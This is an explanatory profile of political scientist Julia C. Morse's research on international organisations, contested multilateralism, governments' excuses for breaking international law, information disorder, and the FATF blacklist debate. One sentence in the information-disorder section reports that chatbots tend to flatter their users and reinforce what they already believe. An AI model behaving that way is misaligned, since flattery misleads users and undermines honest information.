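# Julia C. Morse: career and research on international institutions

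## Who is Julia C. Morse, and how did Morse come to study international institutions?

Julia C. Morse is a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Morse studies international organisations (IOs), the bodies through which states regularly cooperate, such as the United Nations, and in particular how they get governments to follow rules that nobody can force on them. Governments rewrite their banking laws to meet an IO's standards, let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants, and take disputes with their neighbours to a court that cannot enforce its judgments, even though most IOs have no power to punish anyone. Morse tries to explain why governments comply, and how those that don't comply avoid the consequences.

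The longest piece of that research is *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), a book about the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that don't meet them. Morse has also written with Robert Keohane on how dissatisfied states use one institution against another, and with Tyler Pratt on how governments escape blame for breaking international law. Since 2023, Morse has also worked on artificial intelligence governance.

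### Education, government and university posts

Morse earned a bachelor's degree in public policy studies and political science from Duke University in 2004, according to Morse's curriculum vitae (2024). From 2005 to 2008, Morse was an intelligence analyst in the FBI's Counterintelligence Division, which deals with foreign spying. Morse received a master's degree in public affairs from Princeton in 2010 and published a first article, on nuclear security, the same year. Morse then spent 2010–11 at the State Department as a Presidential Management Fellow, in a federal program that recruits people with new graduate degrees. During the fellowship, Morse worked on the sanctions team at the US Mission to the United Nations and analyzed the UN and other international organizations for the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the department's intelligence office.

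Morse hadn't planned to work at the FBI, but sent out dozens of job applications after college and the FBI's was the one that succeeded, according to an undated UC Santa Barbara profile. According to the same profile, Morse came to the politics of information through an interest in regulation and compliance, meaning how institutions try to get actors to follow rules, and the State Department year sharpened Morse's sense of how central information is to politics. Morse first asked whether actors comply and later asked why they do or don't, which brought in legitimacy, subversion and the quieter ways of using information to encourage or coerce.

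This is the university's paraphrase, written long after the events, and people usually see more order in a career looking back than there was at the time. But the dates are consistent with it. Morse worked on UN sanctions before writing a book about a list that costs countries money even though it isn't a sanction.

Morse returned to Princeton for a doctorate in 2011 and finished in 2017. Keohane, a leading theorist of international institutions, chaired the dissertation committee. The other members were Christina Davis, who works on trade and international courts, and Kosuke Imai, a specialist in statistical methods. Keohane and Davis both became Morse's co-authors, Keohane while Morse was still a student.

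After a postdoctoral year at the University of Pennsylvania's Christopher H. Browne Center for International Politics (September 2017 to June 2018), Morse joined UC Santa Barbara as an assistant professor in July 2018. Morse has taught international organizations, international law and human rights, and research design there. An earlier version of Morse's curriculum vitae (Morse, 2023) also lists a term membership of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, from 2019 to 2024. Morse then became a fellow of the Council for 2024–25, overlapping with a visiting fellowship in AI governance at Oxford.

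Morse was most likely promoted to associate professor between May 2025 and April 2026. The 2024 curriculum vitae lists Morse as an assistant professor, as does the Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future?* (2025), the notice for a talk on 1 May 2025. UC Santa Barbara's staff page, *Julia C. Morse*, has listed the rank as associate professor since at least April 2026. The promotion could have come somewhat before May 2025, because institutions are slow to update biographies. For example, the Oxford Martin School's *Dr Julia Morse* has the new rank in its heading and the old one in its text.

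### Formal and informal organisations

Most of Morse's work relies on the distinction between formal and informal IOs. States create a formal IO through a legally binding treaty, and it usually has a permanent staff, or secretariat. The United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, are formal. An informal IO has no founding treaty or legal status, and often has few members and little staff. The G7 and G20 groups of large economies are informal, and so is the FATF.

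Morse describes the growth of international organizations in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection on what older institutions can teach people who want to govern AI. Citing the Correlates of War project, an academic dataset, Morse reports that the number of treaty-based organizations rose from 66 in 1945 to 313 by the end of the Cold War. Morse thinks this probably happened because the United States wanted to institutionalize its leadership, shared norms spread, and there were more countries to join.

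Since then formal IOs have stagnated, while informal ones have grown to nearly 150, more than double the number at the end of the Cold War. Morse's explanation is that treaties take years to negotiate and bring together governments that want different things, so they poorly suit specialised problems such as money laundering or sharing intelligence after a terrorist attack. A small group of like-minded countries can move faster and revise its decisions later. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee, in which central bankers and regulators agree standards for banks, was able to revise its standards because no treaty fixed them. It published the new version, Basel III, in 2011.

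Morse also argues that rules without legal force can be more demanding than binding ones. A government that takes on no legal duty has less to fear from a detailed standard or from other governments checking its compliance, so it will accept more of both. I expect this to hold only up to a point, and one of Morse's own cases, the IAEA, is a large exception. Its inspection system is one of the most intrusive in international politics, and it rests on a treaty. States accepted inspections because they could not otherwise get nuclear technology, and because the United States and the Soviet Union, which rarely agreed, both wanted them.

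Informality also has drawbacks, which Morse (2025), in *Information Fragmentation and Global Governance in Hard Times*, weighs against the gains in speed and detail. Informal IOs are mostly clubs that can end up making rules for countries that aren't members, and voters and legislatures seldom get a say. A treaty at least must be ratified nationally, and under it small and large states are legal equals. Morse does not settle which matters more, and argues that the answer depends on whether one judges an institution by its results or by how it makes decisions.

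### Compliance and Keohane's three functions

Compliance is the degree to which a state does what an international rule or standard requires. A government can comply partially, for example by passing a law against terrorist financing but never prosecuting anyone under it. Compliance is weak evidence that a rule affects what states do, because states tend to sign up to things they were going to do anyway. Realist scholars, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, go further and doubt that international law has any independent effect on state behavior.

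Morse works from a different theory, which Keohane set out in *After Hegemony* (1984). Keohane argued that cooperation could outlast the dominance of the country that had organised it, the United States after the Second World War, because institutions are useful even to governments that care only about their own interests. In Morse's summary, states create IOs to improve the flow of information, increase the consequences of breaking rules, and make cooperation easier.

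A government will hesitate over an agreement if the other side knows more and can exploit the advantage. An IO can narrow the gap by establishing what the problem is, setting a standard of behaviour, or monitoring who meets it. Morse's example of the first task is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. When scientists and policymakers called for such a panel in Toronto in 1988, there was still significant uncertainty about how much human activity was causing global warming. Each IPCC report since then has strengthened agreement among governments on the nature of the risk, and citizens and companies can read the same account because the reports are published. The drawback is that a government that would rather not act can always delay by saying it is waiting for the final consensus.

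Governments can punish countries for breaking rules set by an IO. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for air travel. The United States and the European Union run audits based on those standards, and they may restrict flights from countries that do badly. Because both markets are very large, a poor rating can be ruinous for a country's airlines. In Morse's book, an IO also sets the standard, but banks impose the punishment instead of governments.

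Morse notes that reputation does little to influence states when their interests diverge sharply, and that outsiders will punish a rule breaker only if they have their own reasons to do so. Even a strong legal regime is unlikely to make a government act against what it sees as its core security interests.

International institutions also make cooperation easier in more mundane ways. Meetings bring the same delegates together every year, and the UN publishes a directory, the Blue Book, in which diplomats can look up their counterparts. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, makes cooperation easier on a much larger scale by giving physicists from all over the world a shared place to work on a narrow set of topics, so their governments don't have to negotiate a new arrangement for every experiment.

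The three functions depend on one another, and Morse has worked most on the link between information and punishment. A breach must be visible before anyone can penalise it, and a credible public report may be enough to trigger penalties that the IO itself has no power to impose. This works only if people believe the report, and Morse has recently become more doubtful that they will. In *How information disorder shapes global politics*, Morse told Herrick (2026) that many theories of international relations "assume information is available in a consistent way" and that this is no longer so.

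### Courts, trade and empty seats

Three smaller lines of research apply the same question to particular institutions. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides consent, and it cannot enforce its rulings. In *Protecting Trade by Legalizing Political Disputes*, Davis and Morse (2018) asked why a government would use it. Using data on 190 countries from 1960 to 2013, they found that states are more likely to file cases against important trading partners than against countries they trade little with. They argue that an unresolved political dispute creates uncertainty and puts trade at risk, while a lawsuit isolates the dispute and signals that the government values the relationship.

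Countries that trade a lot may also have more to quarrel about. To address this, Davis and Morse restrict the comparison to neighbours and great powers, and then to pairs of countries with a similar propensity to trade. This helps, but they are still estimating where disputes were likely to arise rather than counting the disputes that never reached the court.

With Ryan Brutger, Morse studied the World Trade Organization (WTO), where panels of experts rule on trade disputes. They argued in 2015 that panels soften their rulings against the United States and the European Union by deciding some of the complainant's claims and declining to rule on others they consider unnecessary to resolve. A narrower defeat is easier for a powerful member to accept, so this restraint should make compliance more likely. It evidently did not satisfy the United States, which has blocked new appointments to the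 WTO's Appellate Body. That body hears appeals from the panels and has been unable to function since 2019. Morse reports that countries brought 92 disputes to the WTO in 2015–2019 and 28 in 2020–2023, a fall from about 18 a year to 7.

The most recent of these projects concerns the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote but many sometimes don't vote. In a 2024 article with Bridget Coggins, Morse examined absence as a strategy that weak states may choose, not just a result of having too few staff to attend. Morse and Coggins have since been working with Jungjae Hong and Annjulie Vester to assemble a dataset on the Assembly's voting from 1990 to 2021.

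## How do states challenge institutions and escape blame for breaking rules?

A government that dislikes an international rule can obey it or walk out, but it can also take the issue to another organisation whose rules suit it better, or found a new one with partners. Morse and Keohane (2014) named this behaviour "contested multilateralism" in their paper of the same name. They argued that even strong countries often challenge one multilateral body through another, because partners bring resources and make the challenge look legitimate. Scholars who emphasise power would instead expect a strong country to act alone when an institution gets in its way.

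They set three criteria. First, an institution with a mission and established rules already governs the issue. Second, a dissatisfied coalition, whose members may or may not belong to that institution, shifts its activity to another one. Third, the second institution's rules or practices conflict with the first's or significantly modify them. Disputes within one organisation, such as conflicting resolutions from the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, don't count. NATO's use of force against Serbia over Kosovo meets the criteria because NATO acted without the Security Council's approval, which challenged the Council's monopoly on authorising force.

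A successful challenge usually creates or enlarges a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue.

### Why threats to leave don't always work

Morse and Keohane start with a coalition that has tried and failed to change an institution from inside. If the coalition has no outside option, meaning another body it could use or build, the institution carries on as before. If it has one, the institution would normally be expected to give way to avoid losing authority. The puzzle is why a coalition ever has to carry out its threat to use the outside option.

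They give two answers. The institution may not believe that dissatisfied governments have an outside option, because those governments have a reason to claim one even when they lack it. Or it may believe them, but a member state or the institution's own bureaucracy can block the change and sees it as a threat to its interests. Labor strikes happen for much the same reasons, although both sides would usually do better to settle early.

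### Moving an issue and founding a rival

The first type of contested multilateralism is regime shifting, a term that Morse and Keohane take from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer. A coalition moves an issue to an existing body with a more favorable mandate or voting rule. Patents are their clearest case. In the late 1970s, American companies went to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) to seek stronger protection for intellectual property in developing countries. But developing countries wanted weaker obligations, and every country has one vote at WIPO.

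The United States and other rich countries therefore took the issue to the trade negotiations that created the WTO. Developing countries wrongly expected those talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods. They also faced threats of American trade sanctions and would have lost the tariff cuts if they had refused the final text. The resulting TRIPS agreement of 1994 set minimum standards for all WTO members and made them enforceable through the WTO's dispute system. WIPO lost much of its authority, though it later recovered some when negotiations at the WTO stalled.

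The second type is competitive regime creation, in which the coalition founds a new body. In 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped a North Korean vessel and found Scud-like missiles on board. The ship went free two days later because nobody had a lawful basis for seizing the cargo. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a navy generally needs the consent of the country whose flag a ship flies before boarding it. The exceptions include piracy and the slave trade, but not weapons smuggling.

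The United States was badly placed to amend the convention, which the Senate has never ratified, and it didn't want to weaken a treaty that helps its own navy operate worldwide. Instead, in May 2003 it announced the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partners. Participants in this informal arrangement agree to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, share intelligence and strengthen their own laws. They also sign boarding agreements with countries that register many foreign ships, which gets around the consent problem for ships flying those countries' flags.

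By November 2012 more than 100 countries had joined the initiative, but China, India, Brazil and South Africa had not. In 2004 the Security Council passed a resolution on proliferation that moved the law somewhat closer to the initiative, but only after China insisted on removing every reference to interdiction.

This second case stretches the concept. The participants promised to stay within existing law, so they changed how navies act under the convention but not its text. Morse and Keohane can include it because their third criterion covers practices as well as rules. That breadth lets the concept cover patents, missiles and vaccines, but also makes it harder to say which disputes between institutions would *not* qualify.

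Morse and Keohane describe the concept and leave explanation for later. They suggest that challenges should be more common after major crises, where several bodies share authority, where changing a rule requires unanimity, and where states have delegated a lot to an independent bureaucracy. They can't test this with their cases, because they chose disputes in which a coalition mounted a challenge. The nearest thing to a counterexample is a children's vaccine programme created in 1990. The World Health Organization (WHO) soon absorbed it, which prevented a rival for a while. The WHO announced the programme's closure in 1999, and the next year a coalition with heavy support from the Gates Foundation founded the vaccine alliance GAVI outside the WHO. A proper test would need many more disputes in which the institution gave way early or the challengers gave up.

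### The Kadi case and the critics

In 2016 the journal *Global Constitutionalism* held a symposium on the paper. The editors pointed out in their introduction, *Agora* (2016), that Morse and Keohane had not asked how contested multilateralism affects global constitutionalism, the idea that international law should come to embody principles such as human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The most useful exchange concerns a legal challenge to Security Council sanctions, a case in the original paper. Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council added nearly 100 names to a list of people and organisations whose assets every state had to freeze. Those listed had no court to appeal to. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi national on the list, sued in the European courts, lost in 2005 and appealed. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that carried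 out the sanctions, ruling that it violated Kadi's rights to a defence, a legal remedy and property.

The Council had ignored earlier complaints, but now it created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. Denmark had proposed the idea in 2005, and few people in the UN system had thought it would ever pass. After a second judgment went against the sanctions in 2010, the Council made removal easier. The sanctions committee had previously needed consensus to remove anyone, but from June 2011 it needed consensus to keep a name on the list if the ombudsperson recommended removing it. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, and by 2013 the process had removed 26 people and refused three.

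Morse and Keohane treated this as regime shifting led by an institution, the Court. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, argued instead that Kadi and others on the list, supported by civil-society groups, did the shifting by taking their complaint to a body that would hear them. This is the better reading, since a court cannot start a case. Morse and Keohane had already partly conceded that the example was awkward, noting that the Court could be seen as ranking below the Council, which would make its ruling close to noncompliance.

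Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl think that who leads a challenge to an institution predicts the result. They also separate dissatisfaction with an institution's policies from dissatisfaction with its structure, which they say Morse and Keohane's cases neglect. States that dislike an institution's structure usually want fewer legal limits on what they can do, while the private people and groups affected by its decisions usually want more. One of their examples is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China and other emerging powers set it up partly because they disliked the World Bank's legal constraints on lending and its Inspection Panel, which holds the Bank to account. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl grant that policy differences and status also played a part. The pattern is plausible, but they offer it as a pair of ideal types with illustrations. It fits Morse and Keohane's land-mine case badly,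 because European governments and campaigners together left a weak treaty to write a stricter one.

De Búrca (2016), in *Contested or competitive multilateralism*, asked what the concept of contested multilateralism adds to a literature that already covers competing regimes and fragmented law. The question is fair, because Morse and Keohane themselves say that terms such as "forum shopping" and "regime complexity" describe aspects of the same thing. Their concept adds the deliberate decision to challenge. It requires a coalition that couldn't get what it wanted, so it excludes cases where institutions came to overlap by accident.

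In *Implications of contested multilateralism for global constitutionalism*, Follesdal (2016) thought that fears for the stability of international law were exaggerated. Follesdal worried more that coalitions fix one problem at a time without considering the effect on the whole system, but added that the existing system is too unjust for challengers to be held to the standards of a fair one.

In *Reply to critics*, Keohane and Morse (2016) separate two meanings of the symposium's central term: a doctrine that some scholars hold, and a set of international arrangements that restrain the exercise of authority. The distinction is helpful because someone who rejects the doctrine can still ask whether a particular challenge left power more restrained, as the Kadi rulings did, or less.

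A later paper, *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, argues more optimistically that challenging an institution hurts cooperation in the short run but can improve it later. Building or using a rival institution is costly, so doing it shows that a coalition is sincere, and the older institution may then accommodate it. The Security Council's behaviour fits this argument well, since it made its largest concession only after the European courts had ruled against the sanctions twice.

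### Arguing about the violation

Challenging an institution in these ways takes allies, money or a sympathetic court. A government that has broken a rule has an easier option, which is to dispute that it did so. Morse has studied this with Tyler Pratt of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, who was a research assistant on the 2014 paper.

Their first article on the subject, *Strategies of Contestation* (2022), is about how governments try to manage their image with their own citizens. A section of the American Political Science Association gave it a best-article award in 2023, according to Morse's curriculum vitae. In many theories of compliance, leaders keep international promises partly because they expect to lose support at home if they are caught breaking them. If a good excuse restores that support, leaders have less reason to keep their promises.

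In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt turned to whether other people will punish the violator. According to Herrick, they distinguish several defences. A government can deny the facts, reinterpret the law, or argue that the law doesn't apply to what it did. Morse and Pratt tested such defences in survey experiments, which compare the answers of people given different versions of a scenario. They asked both Americans and international policy elites how willing they were to punish the violation.

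Credible evidence from an independent authority, such as the UN, countered governments' denials but was much less effective when they reinterpreted the law. Morse called redefining the law's boundaries "a pretty successful strategy."

If a government accused of bombing a hospital denies it, an investigator can produce bomb fragments as evidence. If the government instead says the hospital had lost its legal protection because soldiers were using it, the fragments don't help. The dispute is then about what the law protects and when, and most people have no firm view on that. Russia has used both approaches over Ukraine. Morse notes that its government has offered historical and humanitarian justifications for its actions and spread false claims that Ukrainian forces used chemical weapons.

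The experiments show that the choice of excuse can change how people judge a violation. They are weaker evidence of what governments do, because a government that punishes a violator may have to give up trade or an ally, and survey respondents who favour punishment do not face those losses. Surveying policy elites only partly solves this problem, since they were also answering a questionnaire.

Morse and Pratt are expanding the project into a book, *Damage Control*. In her 2024 curriculum vitae, Morse expected a full draft that autumn and gave the subtitle as "Accountability and Evasion in International Law". They were still writing the book two years later, under the new subtitle "Lies, Evasions, and the Cost of Breaking International Law", according to UCSB Library's notice for a public talk by Morse, *Information Disorder and Global Politics* (2026).

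### Information disorder

The experiments ensure that people see the rebuttal, but in real life they may not. Morse and Pratt (2025) examine what this means for international relations in *Information Disorder and Global Politics*. They define information disorder as a media environment in which anyone can publish, false or misleading material spreads fast, and algorithms amplify sensational content. They date it to the 2010s, when social media began to displace newspapers and broadcasters as gatekeepers. People now produce news from their phones and passively consume headlines and snippets that platforms select to hold their attention.

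Morse and Pratt see three ways this could damage cooperation. First, governments need a shared account of a problem before they can agree on a rule, and the rule then serves as a focal point, a common reference for what they expect of each other. Their example is climate change. Fossil fuel companies spread doubt about the science long before social media existed, but a false 2016 story that tens of thousands of scientists had declared global warming a hoax drew more than half a million shares.

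Governments may also find it easier to escape blame for breaking rules. They can invent circumstances that would justify a violation and support the claim with false news stories or doctored video.

The third danger is that people lose trust in the organisations themselves. UN peacekeepers depend on local people's cooperation, and false stories that they traffic weapons or support terrorists have damaged missions in Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The WHO helped cause a related problem for itself during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Morse's account, it declared an emergency too late, lost credibility, and then found it harder to answer false claims about treatments and vaccines.

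On this argument, democracies may suffer more than autocracies because they depend on voters learning what leaders have done and rewarding or punishing them for it. That dependence is supposed to be an advantage abroad too, because a democratic leader's threats are more believable if voters will punish backing down. Autocratic governments already filter what their citizens see, and they can use the same tools on other countries, where free speech makes it hard to keep the material out. But Morse and Pratt allow that social media may make government more accountable where the state controlled the old media.

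Morse and Pratt treat generative AI as a secondary factor. The disorder predates it, but AI makes convincing fakes cheaper to produce and easier to aim at particular people. They are less sure about the effect of chatbots as a source of news. Chatbots tend to summarise conventional wisdom, which could protect people from falsehoods, but they also tend to flatter their users, which could make them more certain of what they already believe.

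Most of this is prediction. Morse and Pratt ran no new test for the article, and they write mainly about what information disorder "may" or is "likely" to do. They have good evidence that false material circulates widely and that it has done harm in particular cases, such as when disinformation on Facebook contributed to violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. They have much weaker evidence on whether such material changes what governments negotiate, sign or obey, and they call for studies of that question.

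Scholars also disagree about how much misinformation changes beliefs. Morse and Pratt acknowledge the dispute, and some of the evidence they cite points to modest effects. Online disinformation campaigns may not directly change countries' foreign policy alignments, and Russian accounts of the war in Ukraine gained little acceptance in much of the West while finding an audience in parts of the Global South. In the United States, the belief that scientists agree about global warming has become more common, though much less so among Republicans than among other voters. Ordinary partisanship could explain that pattern, which widespread misinformation would not obviously produce. Misinformation that confuses the public also may not confuse ministers, who have intelligence services and expert staff, although some leaders hold on to beliefs that their own intelligence agencies reject.

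The argument that lies lower the penalty for noncompliance looks the strongest of the three, because the lies don't have to win anyone over. A leader who wants to escape punishment needs to create only enough doubt to keep opponents from uniting. The article says little about remedies beyond calling on scholars to look for institutions and norms that can withstand the problem. The UCSB Library notice for Morse's Pacific Views talk, scheduled for 27 October 2026, promised recommendations for policymakers.

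### Safety in obscurity

In the 2025 essay on information fragmentation, Morse thinks that informal bodies, such as the FATF, may cope with disinformation better than the UN or the WHO, which are famous and make good targets. False stories spread when they are provocative and concern something people recognise. Few people recognise a committee of officials drafting technical standards, its work is hard to make exciting, and politicians gain little by attacking it.

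Morse infers this from what is known about fake news, without comparing attacks on the two kinds of organisation, and she acknowledges that informality has drawbacks. The obscurity that keeps propagandists away also keeps out voters and legislators, and small states have to choose between gridlocked organisations that treat them as equals and more flexible ones that may not. As informal bodies multiply, their standards can also conflict, which gives governments more venues for the kind of challenge that Morse and Keohane described.

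The protection is also unlikely to last once an informal body's decisions begin to cause harm. A government whose banks lose business because of an FATF list has good reason to attack the FATF in public.

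## Can a public list with no legal force change what governments do?

The FATF cannot order a bank to do anything, and no country has a legal duty to follow its standards. The G7 created it in 1989 as a temporary task force against drug money, according to Nershi's *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (2021). A year later it published recommendations for stopping money laundering (disguising criminal income as legitimate money), and its members began to review one another's progress. After the attacks of September 2001, it also took on terrorist financing. It had 39 members when Morse described it in a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that promise to follow its standards.

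The FATF publishes two lists, updated each February, June and October. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) explains that the grey list names countries that have serious gaps in their rules and have agreed to fix them. The black list names countries that have made too little progress and aren't cooperating. It consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, and all three are under international sanctions anyway. Morse calls the two lists together the noncomplier list.

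In June 2000, the FATF put 15 jurisdictions on an earlier, openly coercive blacklist and gave its members a range of penalties they could impose, up to full economic sanctions. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama quickly met all the FATF's demands. The present system, which dates from 2010, doesn't threaten most listed countries with such penalties, yet far more governments changed their laws under it.

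*The Bankers' Blacklist* examines this question through laws against terrorist financing. The September 11 hijackers received most of their money by ordinary bank transfer, and no bank flagged the transfers as suspicious. At the time, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. Governments had strong reasons to act, and many passed laws, but the laws had large gaps. Morse counts only about 20 countries with strong laws in 2009 and more than 100 about six years later.

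### From a failing grade to a new law

Morse's explanation is unofficial market enforcement: banks and investors penalise states that an IO has publicly named, although nobody orders them to.

Listing begins with an inspection, in which a team of about five experts typically spends ten working days in a country. The team grades the country's rules on a scale from compliant to non-compliant and assesses how well they work in practice. A country with enough failing grades automatically becomes eligible for listing. If it does too little to improve in the time it is given, the FATF publishes its name and the problems it has to fix. The first of these lists came out in February 2010. Most countries appear under a mild title about "improving global compliance", which Morse attributes to members not wanting to face the political consequences of open sanctions.

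Banks have their own reasons to consult the list. "Know your customer" rules require them to verify their clients' identities and examine riskier clients more closely, and regulators fine banks that don't comply. The United States fined HSBC $1.9 billion in 2012. Because the rules don't specify which clients are riskier, the list gives compliance departments a simple, public criterion that they can put into a risk model and defend to a regulator.

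Banks check payments to and from a listed country more closely, which makes the payments slower and more expensive, and they sometimes close accounts. This hurts firms, families and banks in the listed country. Often the country's banking association warns the government, because senior politicians may never have heard of the FATF. The country's banks end up lobbying for stricter regulation of themselves. The government passes the law, the FATF takes the country off the list, and the extra checks are supposed to stop.

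Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, set two conditions for a public list to change what governments do. The international organization must be a credible assessor of state policy, and the countries it monitors must compete for market resources. Bankers would ignore grades they thought were political, and a government that doesn't need foreign capital has little to lose from a bad one. The second condition implies that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking should comply fastest, and Morse found that they did.

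The first condition is harder to pin down. A cut-off based on grades makes the list look impartial, which may be all a bank needs, but it doesn't make the list a good measure of where dirty money goes. Morse told the UCLA audience that policymakers don't agree on what a high-risk country looks like. The United States has strong rules, but its financial system is so large that even a small criminal share would be a lot of money. Publishing a blacklist isn't enough in itself, either. The European Union's attempt to issue its own in 2019 backfired, as Morse wrote in *The Washington Post* that March.

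The Philippines is Morse's clearest example of the process. The country had been on the 2000 blacklist and had done enough to avoid sanctions. When it went on the grey list under the new system, lending from foreign banks to Philippine banks hardly changed at first. It fell steeply as the listing continued, especially once the FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious category. Sending money home also became much more expensive. The Philippine economy relies on these remittances for part of its growth, and the remittance industry became an important advocate of new laws.

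Lending to one country can fall for many reasons, so this case can't prove much about banks in general. But it suggests that the threat of something worse mattered more than the listing itself. A statistical model that codes a country only as listed or unlisted would average the months when lending held steady with the months when it fell.

### The effect on laws

The book's strongest evidence is about legislation. In 2009, about 20% of the countries that the FATF never listed had strong laws against terrorist financing, while none of the countries it later listed did. The listed countries then overtook the unlisted ones. Morse estimates that a listed country had a nearly 100% chance of adopting such a law within 60 months, compared with about 25% for an unlisted one. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were slower than some of the countries it did.

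Morse also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. Their chance of doing so within five years was only about four times as high, so the eightfold difference is presumably in how quickly countries adopted laws, not in how many had done so by the end.

About 80% of the unlisted countries also lacked a strong law in 2009, and most of them still lacked one years later. So even if the FATF picked the listed countries because their weak rules left the most room to improve, that can't fully explain why they changed their laws. The figures show that listing changed laws, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Listing comes with specific written demands, and a government might pass the law to end the embarrassment, or because it feared the United States, without any bank having done anything.

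### Do banks punish listed countries?

Morse's direct evidence on banks comes from the Bank for International Settlements' quarterly figures on cross-border banking. The 2019 article used the figures for 2010–2015 and adjusted for fixed differences between countries, trends over time and economic conditions such as inflation and debt. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in a country's cross-border bank liabilities, which are roughly what its banks and firms owe to banks abroad.

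Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) tried to replicate this result in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, and published a much fuller version in 2024. They reproduced the 14% fall, but found that it came from only 10 of the 47 listed countries and 656 of 3,288 observations, because Morse's model dropped every quarter in which any control variable was missing. When they removed the controls and used all 47 countries, the fall shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. Removing the controls doesn't seem to explain the smaller estimate, since removing them from the small sample had barely changed the result. They also found a coding error in how the original model handled time, but correcting it made little difference.

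They then extended the data to 2000–2020 and used a newer method designed for cases where countries enter the list at different times. They found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment (foreign holdings of shares and bonds), foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

Some of these null results are stronger than others. The newer method gives a very wide range for quarterly bank liabilities, from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which includes Morse's estimate of a 14% fall. But the simple comparison across all 47 countries gives a range narrow enough to rule out an average fall near 14%, if leaving out the controls is as harmless there as it was in the small sample. Morse's figure may be right for the ten countries with good data, but it doesn't describe the typical listed country.

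To find out why banks might not react, Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people who work on compliance. They learned that banks screen clients against dozens or even hundreds of lists, many of which conflict, and buy detailed client profiles from specialist companies. A standard questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 global banks, has 107 questions for assessing another bank. Nine of the questions mention the FATF, but none mention its lists.

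This account is plausible, but it rests on seven interviews, several of them with people who worked for companies that sell client data. They have a commercial reason to think a list of countries is crude. Lagarda and Verastegui, by contrast, say that many banks build country-risk categories into automated systems and update them when the FATF publishes its decisions. Banks rarely let outsiders see how they decide, so it is hard to tell which description fits more of them.

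### What other studies find

The most recent estimate supports Morse on the direction of the effect. Lagarda and Verastegui, economists at the Inter-American Development Bank, studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They used machine learning to choose control variables and compared inflows in the quarters around a listing with the inflows they would otherwise have expected. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. In a separate test for a sudden break at the date of publication, they found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and capital. Countries that left the list recovered only 40–70% of what they had lost.

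These are large effects, but they depend on the controls. The estimated fall in banking inflows is not statistically significant when the model includes only country and time effects, but it becomes significant when other variables are added, notably US interest rates. That is odd, because US interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, and the model should already remove anything that all countries share in a quarter. The break at publication is better evidence, although quarterly data provide few observations close to the date.

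Payment records point to a smaller and more specific effect. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used monthly data from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. Lagarda and Verastegui report its finding that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number sent. If banks mostly turn away small payments, the number of payments could fall noticeably while the total value of lending hardly changed. That would explain some of the disagreement, though nobody has shown it.

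Nershi also found economic harm, but from the 2000 blacklist. About a third of the listed countries studied had lower GDP per person in the following decade than a weighted average of similar countries. The damage fell on richer countries with large service sectors, while poorer listed countries were almost unaffected. Nershi attributes this list's power to the threat of restrictions by powerful states, so this finding is weak evidence about a list that works without such restrictions.

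### Fear of the list

Case-Ruchala and Nance don't dispute Morse's finding about new laws, but argue that governments comply because they believe being listed will hurt them. They call this a "rational myth", a term from the sociology of organisations for a procedure that people accept because it looks technical and rational, without checking whether it works. The belief is reinforced by evaluations that follow a handbook of nearly 200 pages, consultants who help governments prepare for them, and ratings agencies that comment on the results. They compare this with OPEC, the oil producers' group, which governments treat as though it could set the world oil price.

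Fear of being listed could move governments even if the average harm is small. Suppose a finance minister thinks there is a one-in-five chance that listing will reduce foreign bank lending to the country by 15%, and that otherwise it will have no effect. The average loss is 3%, about the size of the full-sample estimate, and a study of a few dozen countries could easily miss it. Passing a law to avoid the risk is still sensible if the law has few drawbacks. The minister's belief is a myth only if the chance of serious harm is close to zero, and the critics allow that listing may hurt some countries.

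Successful threats are also hard to study because governments with the most to lose have the strongest reason to reform before the FATF lists them. The countries that end up on the list may therefore be the ones that banks can hurt least. Case-Ruchala and Nance reply that they measure the behaviour of banks, and banks are not the ones anticipating a listing. This only partly resolves the problem, because governments' anticipation still affects which countries are listed for banks to react to.

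It matters who is right. If the lists work through fear alone, governments may stop complying once enough of them notice that their neighbours were listed and nothing happened.

Morse and her two critics presented a conference paper in 2023 on where, when and why blacklisting has financial consequences. Her 2024 curriculum vitae lists a joint working paper, "Signal, Noise, or Something in Between", on how listing affects banks' decisions. It doesn't appear to have come out in a journal since. Banks' decisions are the right thing to study, because more regressions on national totals are unlikely to settle how banks make them.

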